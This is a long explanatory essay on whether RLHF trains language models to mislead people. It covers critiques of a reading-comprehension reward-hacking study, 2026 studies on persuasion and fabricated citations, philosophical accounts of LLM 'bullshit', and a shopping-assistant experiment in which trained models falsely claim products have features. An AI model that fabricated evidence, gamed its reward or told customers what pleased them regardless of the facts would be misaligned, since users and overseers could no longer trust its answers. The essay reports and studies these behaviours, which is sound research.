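Chandna and colleagues traced this to the model's input. The code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama-2-7B can take only 4,096 tokens at a time, but that limit is more than eight times what the model received. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one contained enough information to answer the question. It answered no for 88.6% of the stories in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set. These estimates are probably about right, since GPT-4o answered well over 90% of the questions correctly when given the full stories.

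The reward models had less information, since they received none of the story. Both the task-specific and the general model received only the question, the two options, and the answer and argument being scored. A reward model without the story can't check an argument against it. It can reward an argument for sounding like the ones people approved of, and a made-up quotation scores as well as a genuine one if it sounds equally good.

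The policy therefore could not work out most of the answers, and the reward model could not have recognised them. Chandna and colleagues conclude that the policy's best strategy was to guess and invent support for the guess. In the original experiment with the general reward, accuracy was about 52% before reinforcement learning and about 50% afterwards, both close to the 50% expected from random guessing between two options.

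The programming setup had milder problems. The code limited problem descriptions to 384 tokens, which truncated around a third of them, and limited the model's programs to the same length. Chandna and colleagues suggest the output limit may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. They did not test this, and they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the programming result.

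### The rerun with full stories

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward after making three changes. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. They replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which can take 128,000 tokens. Finally, they changed the prompts so that the policy wrote out its reasoning before choosing an answer, instead of choosing first and then justifying the choice. The new prompts also described a check that marks each quotation as genuine or not.

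Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during reinforcement learning, and the reward rose with it. This reversed the original pattern, since training the policy to maximize the reward model's score made it more accurate when both models had the story. In the previous section's table, the policy had moved from the row for a model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones towards the row for a model that can.

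Three things had changed, so Chandna and colleagues ran an ablation, undoing one change to isolate its effect. They kept the newer model and the new prompts but shortened the policy's stories again and withheld the story from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full story caused most of the improvement.

Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking here as a rising reward combined with falling accuracy. In their ablation, it disappeared before they restored the missing stories, so the newer model or the new prompts must have removed it. They did not test those two changes separately. Their summary nevertheless attributes the reward hacking in the original simulation entirely to the missing information, which the ablation doesn't support. They argue that either explanation would show the original result to be fragile. That is fair, but it doesn't establish that the missing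 information was the only cause.

Chandna and colleagues' definition also requires correctness to fall, whereas Wen and colleagues' central claim was that approval rose while correctness stayed about the same. A policy whose accuracy stayed near chance could still be learning to write more persuasive arguments. Only human evaluators could establish whether it was, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They did not rerun the task-specific reward model or the programming training either. Each run with full stories needed eight A100 processors for about three days, and their academic budget was tight.

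### The reply on intent and realism

The version posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025 includes a reply from the original researchers. They maintain that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because the study was meant to show what happens when supervision is poor. They describe it as a "model organism", a model that researchers build with a particular fault to study it. They did not instruct the model to deceive anybody, train it on deceptive examples or explicitly reward deception. They argue that if an exploitable reward were enough to make the outcome intentional, any training on human preferences would count as intentional too.

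They defend the realism of withholding the story from the reward model by saying that this represents people who have too little time to check a long text. They add that common training software also truncates inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts even if the largest laboratories can. They accept that intention is a matter of degree and that people may disagree about what counts as intentional.

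The reply is convincing about intent, because no one designed the reward to favor fabricated statistics or tangled code specifically. These techniques misled the evaluators anyway.

It is weaker on realism. A hurried reader who has the passage can still search it for a name or check a quotation, as the study's own evaluators could, but a reward model without the passage can't. The researchers also cite earlier experiments in which human judges did not have the full text, but Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other help, such as opposing arguments and a tool that verified quotations. Shortening the policy's own input is also unrelated to poor supervision, because it deprives the model of the means to answer correctly however good its supervisors are.

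The original paper also gave readers little warning that the models had limited access to the stories. It contrasted its "standard, innocuous practices" with studies that used brittle rewards, which makes it hard to read as a model organism study. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the story, so Chandna and colleagues go slightly too far when they write that the paper never mentions the limited information. But the table also omits the story from the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it, and the paper never mentions that the stories were cut. A reader could easily assume that the full story was provided throughout.

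### What the reading experiment can still show

The human results still hold despite the dispute. Thirty-five paid readers, who could see the passage and had money at stake, accepted about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers on the questions used for comparison. Chandna and colleagues question why training produced such convincing answers and how often ordinary training would do so.

On that second point, the study is now weak evidence that RLHF made a model more persuasive when it could have made it more accurate. Greater accuracy was mostly out of reach, and the reward model had no way to reward it directly. When Chandna and colleagues made greater accuracy possible, training produced it. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and they note that this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. But they argue that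 this experiment reveals little about how strong the incentive is when developers train on paid raters' judgements in the normal way.

The same flaws make the reading experiment unusually relevant to models that do not know the truth. A policy that saw only a tenth of the story usually could not know whether the Belphins were robots, but its arguments still became more convincing, with better quotations, fewer contradictions and impressive numbers. If it answered B regardless of the question, as the published starting model usually did, its answer did not reflect any judgement about the story. Although Wen and colleagues did not set out to study ignorance, their experiment is a fairly clear case of a model learning to defend answers that it could not have known to be right or wrong.

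However, accuracy on the reading task improved when Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness. If that run used the same shortened stories, the policy must have had some evidence about the right answers, perhaps because the opening of a story settles a minority of the questions or because the wording of the options contains clues. So the policy was probably not completely ignorant on every question.

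The criticism applies less to the programming result. The model received most problem descriptions in full, and the reward depended on whether the programs worked, though only on two simple inputs. The result's weaknesses are that there were few evaluators and that the reward did not come from people. It is also harder to tell what the model knew. If a model writes a program that fails on large inputs, it may be unable to write a better one, or it may be able to but have had no reward for doing so.

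### Newer models, newer evaluators

A full replacement for the disputed study would train a current model on human ratings, give the model and its raters all the relevant information, and have people judge its outputs from before and after training. Studies from 2026 cover different parts of this design.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether reward and accuracy still diverge when nobody has withheld information. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each problem and solution and judged whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of eight such verdicts that were favourable. In the baseline version, where the judge had no help, accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined while the reward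 kept rising. The judge's verdicts also became less reliable during training.

This result answers part of Chandna and colleagues' criticism. The problems were complete, so truncated inputs cannot explain the result, and the judge was a capable model that could solve about two-thirds of the problems. But the evaluator was a model throughout, so the experiment can't show that people would have accepted the wrong solutions. It also doesn't isolate cases where the model didn't know the answer. When Kenton and colleagues used a program to check the answers instead, the same starting model reached about 77%, so at least some of the baseline's errors were on problems that it could have learned to solve.

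Other experiments used people but did not train the model. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 tricky questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the assistant to argue for the right answer every time with some participants and for a wrong answer every time with others.

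When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded participants 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%. Jones and colleagues conclude that the two were equally persuasive in that condition. RLHF raters normally lack feedback too, since nobody tells them afterwards which answer was true. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

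Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, obtained a similar result with a more capable model. They had Claude Opus 4.5 argue for one of two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, the true one in one run and the false one in another. The person judging could ask the model questions, a setup meant to resemble the supervision in RLHF. People chose the correct statement 51.25% of the time before the conversation and 48.75% afterwards, which is no real change. If a model argues equally well for true and false statements, people who follow it will be right about 50% of the time, which is close to these results.

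Neither experiment shows that RLHF caused the persuasiveness, because the researchers assigned the false positions. Both do show that the gap between human approval and correctness, on which Wen and colleagues' argument depends, persists in newer models. However, unlike the readers in the QuALITY experiment, these participants had no source text to check.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, compared stages of training. They trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B first on conspiracy websites, which stopped it from refusing requests to be persuasive, and then on persuasive arguments. Finally, they trained it to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments for the same claim. The 835 American participants reported their views on ten political questions, such as whether to keep the penny, before and after reading texts about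 them.

Imitating persuasive arguments increased the model's effect on people's views by 0.30 standard deviations. Training on preferences added only 0.03, which was not significant. That counts against any simple rule that preference training makes models more persuasive, but the setup differed considerably from Wen and colleagues'. The method, identity preference optimisation, learns from a fixed set of paired arguments. PPO instead trains on the model's own new outputs, so it can reinforce a trick that was absent from the data. The political questions also had no correct answers, so the model could not convince participants of wrong ones.

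Publicly released models also invent evidence, a tactic that persuaded readers in Wen and colleagues' study. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 openly available versions of language models, some with pretraining only and others with later training. Some questions had no correct citation, so any source a model offered for them was fabricated. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before later training and 56.7% after it. Asking for citations also raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in the models with later training than in those without it.

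A simple automatic evaluator that scored only surface features of citations, not whether the sources existed, scored the later models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. If raters judge the same way, their ratings would reward fabrication. But Naboulsi used no human evaluators and did not vary the reward during training. A model that had only learned to follow instructions would also produce more citations when asked for them. Naboulsi's prediction that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting also proved wrong. Naboulsi answers the question in the study's title with "possibly, but not proven".

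## Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit, applied to language models

Wen and colleagues' reading model produced arguments for answers that it usually could not check, which looks like bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. Many writers have applied the term to language models. But Frankfurt was writing about people, and philosophers disagree about whether the concept makes sense for a program that may have no beliefs or intentions.

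### The liar and the bullshitter

Frankfurt argues in *On Bullshit* (published as an essay in 1986 and as a book in 2005) that nobody can lie without thinking they know the truth. A man who lies about how much money is in his pocket must have a belief about how much is there. For the lie to work, it must also fit the surrounding facts, so the truth constrains what he can say.

A bullshitter is free of that constraint. Frankfurt describes a Fourth of July orator who praises his blessed country and its divinely guided founders. The orator isn't trying to give anybody false beliefs about American history, and he hardly minds what the crowd believes about it. He wants people to think of him as a patriot. (Frankfurt calls this speech humbug, which he treats as a politer word for much the same thing.)

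The liar hides that he is leading people away from what he believes is true, while the bullshitter hides only that he has no central interest in whether his statements are true. The bullshitter may even get every fact right. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which can be an exact copy and still be fake because of how it was made. On this view, the genuine quotations in the reading experiment could be bullshit as much as the invented statistics.

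Bullshit can be carefully crafted. Frankfurt's clearest examples come from advertising, public relations and politics, where skilled people use market research and opinion polls to get every word right. RLHF is more like this work than like idle talk, because it also adjusts a model's wording to people's recorded reactions.

Frankfurt thinks bullshit is unavoidable whenever people have to talk about things they don't know. His examples are public figures, and citizens who feel obliged to have an opinion on everything. A benchmark that gives no credit for "I don't know" puts similar pressure on a language model.

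Frankfurt also calls bullshit a greater enemy of the truth than lying. A liar still keeps track of the facts, if only to avoid them, but a habitual bullshitter may stop doing so altogether. This is a claim about human character, and Frankfurt gives no evidence for it.

### Four conditions and their critics

Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, follows the philosopher Andreas Stokke in reducing Frankfurt's account of the bullshitter to four conditions:

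1. She does not care whether what she says is true.
2. She does not care what her audience believes.
3. She means to hide from her audience that she is bullshitting.
4. She is not lying, because nobody can lie and bullshit at once.

Fisher gives the example of a politician who tells a town's residents that they are what makes it wonderful. He doesn't know or care whether this is true. He also doesn't care whether they believe it, as long as they think he is sincere.

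Critics have offered apparent counterexamples to all four conditions, as Fisher notes. Some bullshitters care a great deal about truth. A student who hasn't read the set book might fill an exam answer with empty remarks but check that each one is true, because the examiner deducts marks for errors. Frankfurt's text partly answers this, since he allows that a bullshitter may watch the facts insofar as they help him get away with what he says. But if only a concern for truth in itself counts, a witness who testifies accurately just because she fears a perjury charge would be bullshitting, which seems wrong.

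It is also doubtful that bullshit must exclude lying. A job applicant who bullshits her way through an interview may claim one qualification she knows she doesn't have. Frankfurt could say that this claim is a lie and the rest is bullshit, but he describes bullshitting one's way through something as a whole programme of faking, and it is hard to see why such a programme couldn't contain a lie.

The condition about the audience's beliefs is stricter than Frankfurt requires. He wrote only that a bullshitter may not intend to deceive people about the facts, which leaves open that some do. The condition also fits badly with training on approval, which rewards answers that people believe. In this respect, a model trained on approval is more like a salesman than like Fisher's politician.

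An anecdote in Frankfurt's essay is relevant to whether a bullshitter has to hide anything. Fania Pascal, who was recovering from having her tonsils out, told Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. He replied in disgust that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. Pascal was surely not trying to mislead him about what she knew, so if her remark was bullshit, bullshit doesn't require concealment.

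The Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog objects that Fania Pascal's remark was ordinary figurative language and that any bullshit came from Wittgenstein. Frankfurt doesn't quite endorse Wittgenstein's accusation either. He calls the reaction absurdly intolerant, and uses the story to explain what Wittgenstein thought he had heard. The anecdote is therefore weak support for the claim that bullshit doesn't require concealment. Frankfurt's conclusion from it, that indifference to how things really are is the essence of bullshit, supports the claim better.

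Other philosophers define bullshit differently. Fisher lists proposals that define bullshitting as speaking without adequate evidence, with indifference towards inquiry, or with too little concern for the audience. In a 2002 reply to Frankfurt, G. A. Cohen located the fault in the text. He was interested in writing so unclear that nobody can clarify it, which even a sincere author can produce. Frankfurt agreed that this was also bullshit, but of a different kind.

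### Soft and hard bullshit

In June 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, published an article called "ChatGPT is bullshit". According to Times Higher Education, people read it more than 400,000 times within weeks. The article criticised the word "hallucination", which suggests that a model is trying to describe the world and has misperceived it. Hicks and colleagues thought the word would encourage people to try to fix false outputs by changing the model's inputs.

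"ChatGPT is bullshit" defines bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. It is hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead people about what he is up to, and soft bullshit if not. Frankfurt's official account covers only hard bullshit, because it requires the speaker to conceal what he is up to.

Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit because it is indifferent to the truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they reflect its design, and in the researchers' view its designers made it to write convincing text, not accurate text.

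Lacking the intention to tell the truth is not enough to make a speaker indifferent to it, which leaves a gap in the first half of this argument. A liar also lacks that intention but is not indifferent to the truth. Hicks and colleagues therefore need the further claim that a system with no attitude to the truth counts as indifferent. The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* makes the same inference when it argues that a model is bullshitting because it contains nothing that could care about the right answer.

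Hicks and colleagues are more tentative about hard bullshit. They argue that training resembles selective breeding, that such selection can give a thing a purpose, and that ChatGPT's purpose is to pass for a speaker with beliefs and intentions. They add, following Dennett, that attributing this aim to ChatGPT helps predict its behaviour. But ChatGPT would then be hiding its lack of a mind, whereas Frankfurt's bullshitter hides his lack of interest in the truth. A chatbot that introduces itself as an AI program does not hide that it lacks a mind, yet its users may still wrongly assume that it has some basis for its answers.

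The deception could instead come from people. Hicks and colleagues discuss a student who hands in an essay by ChatGPT, wanting the marker to think that an attentive person wrote it. The linguist Mark Liberman suggests the phrase "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy" in a Language Log post named after their article, *ChatGPT is bullshit*. This avoids attributing any attitude to the program, but whether its output is bullshit then depends on what its owners know. A shop that advertised its assistant as a camera expert would be bullshitting through it if the shop knew that the assistant guesses, but not if it sincerely believed the claim, even if the assistant gave the same answers.

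### Whether a rock would qualify

If having no attitude to the truth were enough for indifference to it, rocks would be indifferent too. Hicks and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that rocks, unlike ChatGPT, don't produce meaningful text that looks like assertion.

That excludes rocks from being bullshitters, but it doesn't show that having no attitude is the same as being indifferent. Frankfurt's bullshitter can care about the truth, and he has a motive that leads him to ignore it. Fisher therefore doubts that a mindless system can be indifferent, if indifference is a state of mind. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* also calls the accusation a category mistake, like calling a mathematical function indifferent to its output.

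Fisher also questions whether a mindless system says anything at all. Wind in the trees can make a "shhh" noise without telling anybody to be quiet, and pebbles that happen to spell "hi" don't greet anyone. On the usual view, saying something requires the right intentions, so if ChatGPT has none, it makes no statements whose truth it could be indifferent to.

The Magic 8 Ball is a toy designed to answer yes-or-no questions with a random stock phrase such as "It is certain". Few people would accuse it of bullshitting, probably because nobody is supposed to take its answers as information. Similarly, Frankfurt says that friends in a bull session aren't bullshitting when they try out opinions they may not hold, because they all know what is going on. A shop's chatbot differs from the toy mainly because the shop offers it as a source of product information.

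An investigator could also understand indifference without reference to minds, by asking whether the assistant's answer would have been different if the facts had been different. The uninformed camera assistant's answer would have been the same. Researchers have proposed a Bullshit Index to measure something similar. But a Magic 8 Ball's answers don't depend on the facts either, so matching Frankfurt's bullshitter also requires speech that serves some purpose other than truth.

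DeVilling finds this ingredient in the reward. On this account, an assertion is bullshit if it is governed by the payoff from impressing an audience rather than by the evidence. The camera assistant qualifies, since its answers became assertive only because raters approved of assertive answers, whereas no such payoff shaped the behaviour of the rock or the toy. DeVilling calls the result "bullshit without bullshitter".

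The argument from training on approval is better than one based on next-word prediction, the process Hicks and colleagues emphasise, because training on approval provides something closer to the orator's motive. Still, a reward is not a motive, and DeVilling is wrong to present the extension to reward functions as part of Frankfurt's own analysis, because Frankfurt's essay discusses only people.

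### Fisher's definition for systems without minds

Fisher still accuses language models of bullshitting, but defines it without reference to mental states. A system commits "mindless bullshitting" if it responds to a fact-seeking prompt with content that could be true or false, without having assessed whether it is true. Requests for fiction don't count, because the user doesn't want facts. The criterion is whether available information that could confirm or refute the answer constrains what the system produces.

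Fisher illustrates this with John Major, the British prime minister from 1990 to 1997. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when Major fell into a pond, an event Fisher had never heard of. ChatGPT dated it to the summer of 1992 and described him emerging soaked and smiling. In November, the same prompt produced the reply that no record of such an incident existed. Fisher acknowledges that other users went on getting invented stories, even though this reply made it look as if ChatGPT had started checking its answers. A correct answer, whether a denial or a date, doesn't prove that a system checked anything.

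Several kinds of check would satisfy the definition. A system could compare its draft with online sources before showing it to the user, look up the relevant text before writing, or pass a calculation to a program such as Wolfram|Alpha. The answer doesn't have to be true, and the source doesn't have to be good. Fisher points out that people who sincerely repeat what they learned from poor evidence aren't bullshitting either.

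The definition separates the uninformed camera assistant from the one with the mistyped data sheet, because the second assistant consulted a source. Fisher also imagines a system that checks its answers and releases only the false ones. That system would be doing something like lying, roughly as the assistant with the correct specification did.

But a check has to be able to affect the answer. Hicks and colleagues objected in 2024 that a model connected to a database may send it the wrong query, misinterpret the result, or use it only to sound more convincing. A system that retrieves a specification but writes the same reply whatever the specification contains has not used it to check anything. One can test for this by changing the specification and seeing whether the reply changes.

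It is also unclear what counts as assessing a claim inside a model. Fisher takes ordinary next-word generation to involve no assessment, "as far as we know". But the GPT-4 results suggest that a model may have a usable measure of its own confidence. If that measure makes the model more likely to give right answers, it partly serves as a check, without any outside source. Fisher's definition doesn't settle whether this is enough to count as assessment, so applying it would require evidence about how a particular model produced a particular answer.

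### Judging the answer alone

Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) would avoid these questions by following Cohen and looking for bullshit in the output. Wyatt, in *Output first*, reports three reasons they give. First, models that developers have tuned for correctness seem to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. Second, comparing a model with a human bullshitter treats the model as something that could have cared about the truth, which is contentious. Third, by Hicks and colleagues' account, everything a language model writes is bullshit.

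Wyatt illustrates the last complaint with two cases. In one, a user asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on theories of truth, and it lists five that don't exist. In the other, a user asks Claude to review a draft paper, and it finds serious flaws that the author had missed. Most people would call only the list bullshit, but Hicks and colleagues have to call the review bullshit too.

An account based on outputs still needs a definition of bullshit. Wyatt starts from one by Florian Cova, who argues that bullshit can track the truth. In an example of the kind Cova uses, a waiter tells a tourist that a dish of sardines in oil is the "Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence", which loosely describes it. For Cova, an assertion is bullshit if it seems to contribute something interesting to an inquiry, but a minimally competent person who looked more closely would find that it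 contributes much less.

Cova takes "looking closely" to mean using information that is easy to get. One of the wrong programs in Wen and colleagues' study passed every test that its evaluator wrote. If a minimally competent person couldn't easily find such a mistake, the program isn't bullshit on Cova's definition. This is awkward, because training that hides errors better would then produce less bullshit.

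Wyatt's own definition is simpler. An assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. This definition counts well-hidden errors as bullshit, but it doesn't distinguish between the ways an answer can go wrong. The table applies three of the definitions to the camera example and to an added case in which the camera happens to be waterproof.

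| The assistant's reply | Hicks and colleagues | Fisher | Wyatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, despite a correct specification | Bullshit | Closer to a lie | Bullshit |
| False, because of a mistyped data sheet | Bullshit | Not bullshit | Bullshit |
| False, with no information | Bullshit | Bullshit | Bullshit |
| True by luck, with no information | Bullshit | Bullshit | Not bullshit |

Only Fisher's definition separates the uninformed assistant from the other two. Wyatt does not deny that it matters how an answer came about, but treats this as a separate question and defines bullshitting as running a process that produces bullshit more often than not. An assistant that guesses and is right 60% of the time would therefore not be bullshitting. How the answer came about is the important question for somebody who wants to know whether there is a hidden truth to look for or a data sheet to correct.

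### Models that training rewards for accuracy

Many of the rewards developers use to train models depend at least partly on whether an answer is right, not only on whether it pleases people. DeVilling exaggerates in claiming that the reward contains no pressure towards truth. *The intellectual bankruptcy of anti-AI academic alarmism* exaggerates just as much when it attacks the bullshit label and calls generative AI "accuracy-driven".

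A partial reward for accuracy doesn't by itself refute the charge of bullshit. Frankfurt's bullshitter can pay attention to the facts when they are useful to him, and convincing bullshit usually contains much truth. One can ask of both a person and a model what happens when the truth stops being useful. When raters approved assertive answers equally often whether they were right or wrong, even the camera assistant that could tell the difference gained little by using that ability.

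Even with a perfect reward for accuracy, an assistant that earns nothing for "I don't know" will keep guessing when it doesn't know the answer. DeVilling's definition no longer applies to this assistant, because its reward doesn't depend on impressing anyone, but Fisher's still does, because the assistant hasn't assessed its answer. Fisher's definition seems to fit better with Frankfurt's remark that people bullshit when they have to talk without knowing.

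It therefore makes more sense to call particular answers bullshit than to apply the label to language models as a whole. The same model may work out a sum but make up a camera's specifications. Wyatt similarly describes two models that are asked when Sally Hemings, a woman enslaved by Thomas Jefferson, was born. One was trained only on recent medical articles and always answers. The other was trained on a wide range of texts about early American history and answers only when it has the information. Only the medical model is disposed to produce bullshit on this question.

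How a model responds to correction may also help to distinguish them. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called “Bullshit”* describes informal trials in which ChatGPT and DeepSeek were given the same prompts several times. ChatGPT more often revised its later claims after a correction, while DeepSeek often acknowledged the correction and then kept using the mistake. The trials were not scored, so they are poor evidence about the two systems, but the behaviour is worth testing.

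In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) approaches the problem through the functions of artefacts, drawing partly on the philosopher Larry Wright. Roughly, Wright holds that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. A broken thermometer still has the function of showing the temperature, so people call it faulty rather than a bullshitter. If a shop keeps its AI assistant because customers usually get correct answers, a wrong answer might be the same kind of fault. But the assistant's style may be there because raters liked it, so parts of one system can have different functions. This makes it hard to accept the claim by Hicks and colleagues that designers simply made ChatGPT to convince.

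### Uses and limits of the label

Routledge argues that Fisher, Tigard, and Gunkel and Coghlan either fail to answer Hicks and colleagues on their own terms or do so only in part. This seems partly right, since Fisher changes the definition of bullshitting and Gunkel and Coghlan look for bullshit in a different place. Routledge replies that the critique of ChatGPT has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims. Hicks and colleagues could accept one such implication, that a model's correct and useful answers are bullshit too, because Frankfurt never required bullshit to be false. But the label then doesn't help a user tell Claude's review from ChatGPT's invented articles.

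Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, asks when it is a good idea to call bullshit on an AI program. Tigard advises readers to understand how language models work and what they produce, and to learn to recognise bullshit. The disagreement over definitions shows how difficult recognising bullshit is.

The label "bullshit" is most useful as a correction to "hallucination" and "lie". It explains why a true answer can be as poorly founded as a false one, and why a model may invent a source without having identified a true one. It doesn't explain why only some inventions convince people, or how often a model will invent something. *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) rejects "bullshit", "hallucination" and "confabulation", arguing that none of these mental metaphors helps us understand factual errors better.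 *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (Routledge, 2025) prefers memorable names for specific faults. That seems right for anyone who has to fix a model, since "ignores the data sheet" suggests a repair, unlike "bullshits".

Models also differ from Frankfurt's human bullshitter because they can't be held responsible for what they say. Flenady and Sparrow (2025), in *Cut the bullshit*, accept that AI output may be mostly accurate, but still call it bullshit. They argue that anyone who makes a claim takes on a duty to defend it. A human bullshitter neglects this duty, but other people can hold him to it. Their main concern is that nobody can do this with a model, which leaves what they call a "testimony gap". A customer who ruins a camera by snorkelling with it can demand an explanation from the shop, but if the shop's AI assistant had no information about whether the camera was waterproof, nobody there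 may be able to say why it told the customer that it was.

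## What assistants trained for user satisfaction say when they lack the facts

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a real experiment close to the example of the assistant that calls a camera waterproof without any information about it. The experiment compared shopping assistants before and after training for customer satisfaction, and varied whether the assistant had the fact the customer wanted. The paper also proposes the Bullshit Index, a numerical measure of a model's indifference to truth.

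### A shop with gaps in its data sheets

The experiment takes place in a simulated online shop called Marketplace. A customer chooses between three products, such as televisions, and can see only their prices. The assistant also has a data sheet with eight features of each product. The customer names a required feature and asks which products have it.

For each of 1,200 scenarios, the researchers took the cheapest product and wrote three versions of its data sheet, with the required feature listed as present, absent or "not specified". They chose the cheapest product because it would please the customer most if it had the feature, so an honest "no" or "I don't know" would be especially disappointing. Another language model then classified what the assistant said about the feature in each reply as positive, negative or uncertain.

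The trained assistants came from the same team's earlier paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b on 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations. The team calls this RLHF, but a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, made the comparisons instead of people. It played the customer, decided what to buy and picked the conversation with the better service, all before finding out whether the product had the feature. The team also tested feedback given afterwards.

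During this training, the simulated customers became more satisfied but made worse purchases. The researchers gave a score of −1 if the customer bought a product without the required feature and 0 if the customer bought nothing. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on whether a cheaper one would also have met the customer's need. For Llama-2-7b, the average score fell below zero, so customers would have done better on average by buying nothing.

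The table gives the results for Llama-3-8b before and after training.

| Data sheet | Assistant says yes | Assistant is uncertain | Assistant says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

Before training, the assistant usually gave the answer that its data sheet supported, but afterwards it usually said yes, whatever the sheet contained. The sheet supported 73% of its positive claims before training and 39% after. Because the three versions of the sheet were equally common, an assistant that said yes every time would have reached 33%. Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way, with positive claims rising from 22.3% to 79.1% for unspecified features and from 18.8% to 70.9% for absent ones.

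For unspecified features, training made the assistant guess more often and also pushed its guesses toward yes. Before training, it gave a definite answer in 38% of these cases, split fairly evenly between yes and no. After training, it gave a definite answer in 90% of cases, nearly always yes. A customer hoping for a particular feature rewards only a yes, whereas a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards a guess in either direction.

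Liang and colleagues conclude that training amplified unsupported positive claims more when a feature's value was unspecified than when the feature was absent, but this depends on the measure used. The odds of saying yes rose about 21-fold for unspecified features and about 16-fold for absent ones, while the percentage of yes answers roughly quadrupled for unspecified features and rose almost sixfold for absent ones.

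### Whether the assistant knew about the gap

The assistant doesn't know the answer only in the "not specified" row. If the sheet lists a feature as absent, answering yes contradicts information in the assistant's prompt. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting false statements by language models, calls a falsehood contextual when the transcript alone is enough to show that the model had reason to believe otherwise.

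This is strong evidence that the model gave false answers despite reading the data sheet correctly, though a small model can misread one. Llama-3-8b answered yes for 11.8% of absent features even before training, but misreading could explain the rise to 67.9% only if training had made the model much worse at reading. Yet the trained model still answered no over four times as often when the feature was absent as when the sheet didn't specify it, so the sheet still partly influenced its answers.

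When the sheet doesn't specify the feature, the assistant has no basis for saying yes, though the answer may be true. Liang and colleagues still count it as deceptive. Their case is better than it may seem, because the assistant did know that the sheet didn't specify the feature. A customer who hears that a television has HDR (high dynamic range, a picture feature) will normally assume that the shop's product information supports this. That assumption is false even if the television does have HDR.

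In one transcript, all three televisions had the entry "HDR capability not specified". The trained assistant wrote that it had checked the options, that two of them were likely to have HDR, and that the third did not specify it. The assistant could evidently report such a gap, but did so for only one television. In another transcript, the customer wanted a microwave with a quick-start button. The untrained assistant said that the sheet didn't clearly specify this for the cheapest microwave. The trained assistant said that all three microwaves had the button, and recommended the cheapest.

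The researchers selected these transcripts, and a model that reports a gap in one sentence may not detect it in the next. But before training, Llama-3-8b answered "uncertain" for 62.3% of unspecified features, so it could often recognise when a feature was unspecified. It probably kept much of that ability, in which case the trained assistant lacked facts about the product but could often detect that they were missing. Marketplace does not test the harder case of the uninformed camera assistant, where nothing in the prompt marks the missing fact.

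### The Bullshit Index

Liang and colleagues argue that training didn't so much confuse the model about the truth as make it less committed to reporting it. This requires a comparison between what the model claims and what it believes, which the Bullshit Index is meant to provide:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

r = (m₁ − m₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q))

For each claim, p is the model's measured belief, the probability it gives that the claim is true. m₁ is the average of p over products for which the assistant said yes, and m₀ is the average over those for which it said no. σ is the standard deviation of p over all products, and q is the share of yes answers. r is the ordinary correlation between belief and claim, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0.

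Suppose an assistant assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 to four cameras being waterproof. The standard deviation of these probabilities is 0.316. If the assistant says yes to every camera except the one at 0.3, the average probability is 0.567 for the yes answers and 0.3 for the no answer. The correlation is 0.267/0.316 × √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.37, and the index is 0.63. The table compares this with other sets of answers about the same cameras.

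| Answers, from highest belief to lowest | Correlation | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no, no | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Yes, yes, no, yes | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| No, no, yes, yes | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| Yes, yes, yes, yes | Undefined | Undefined |

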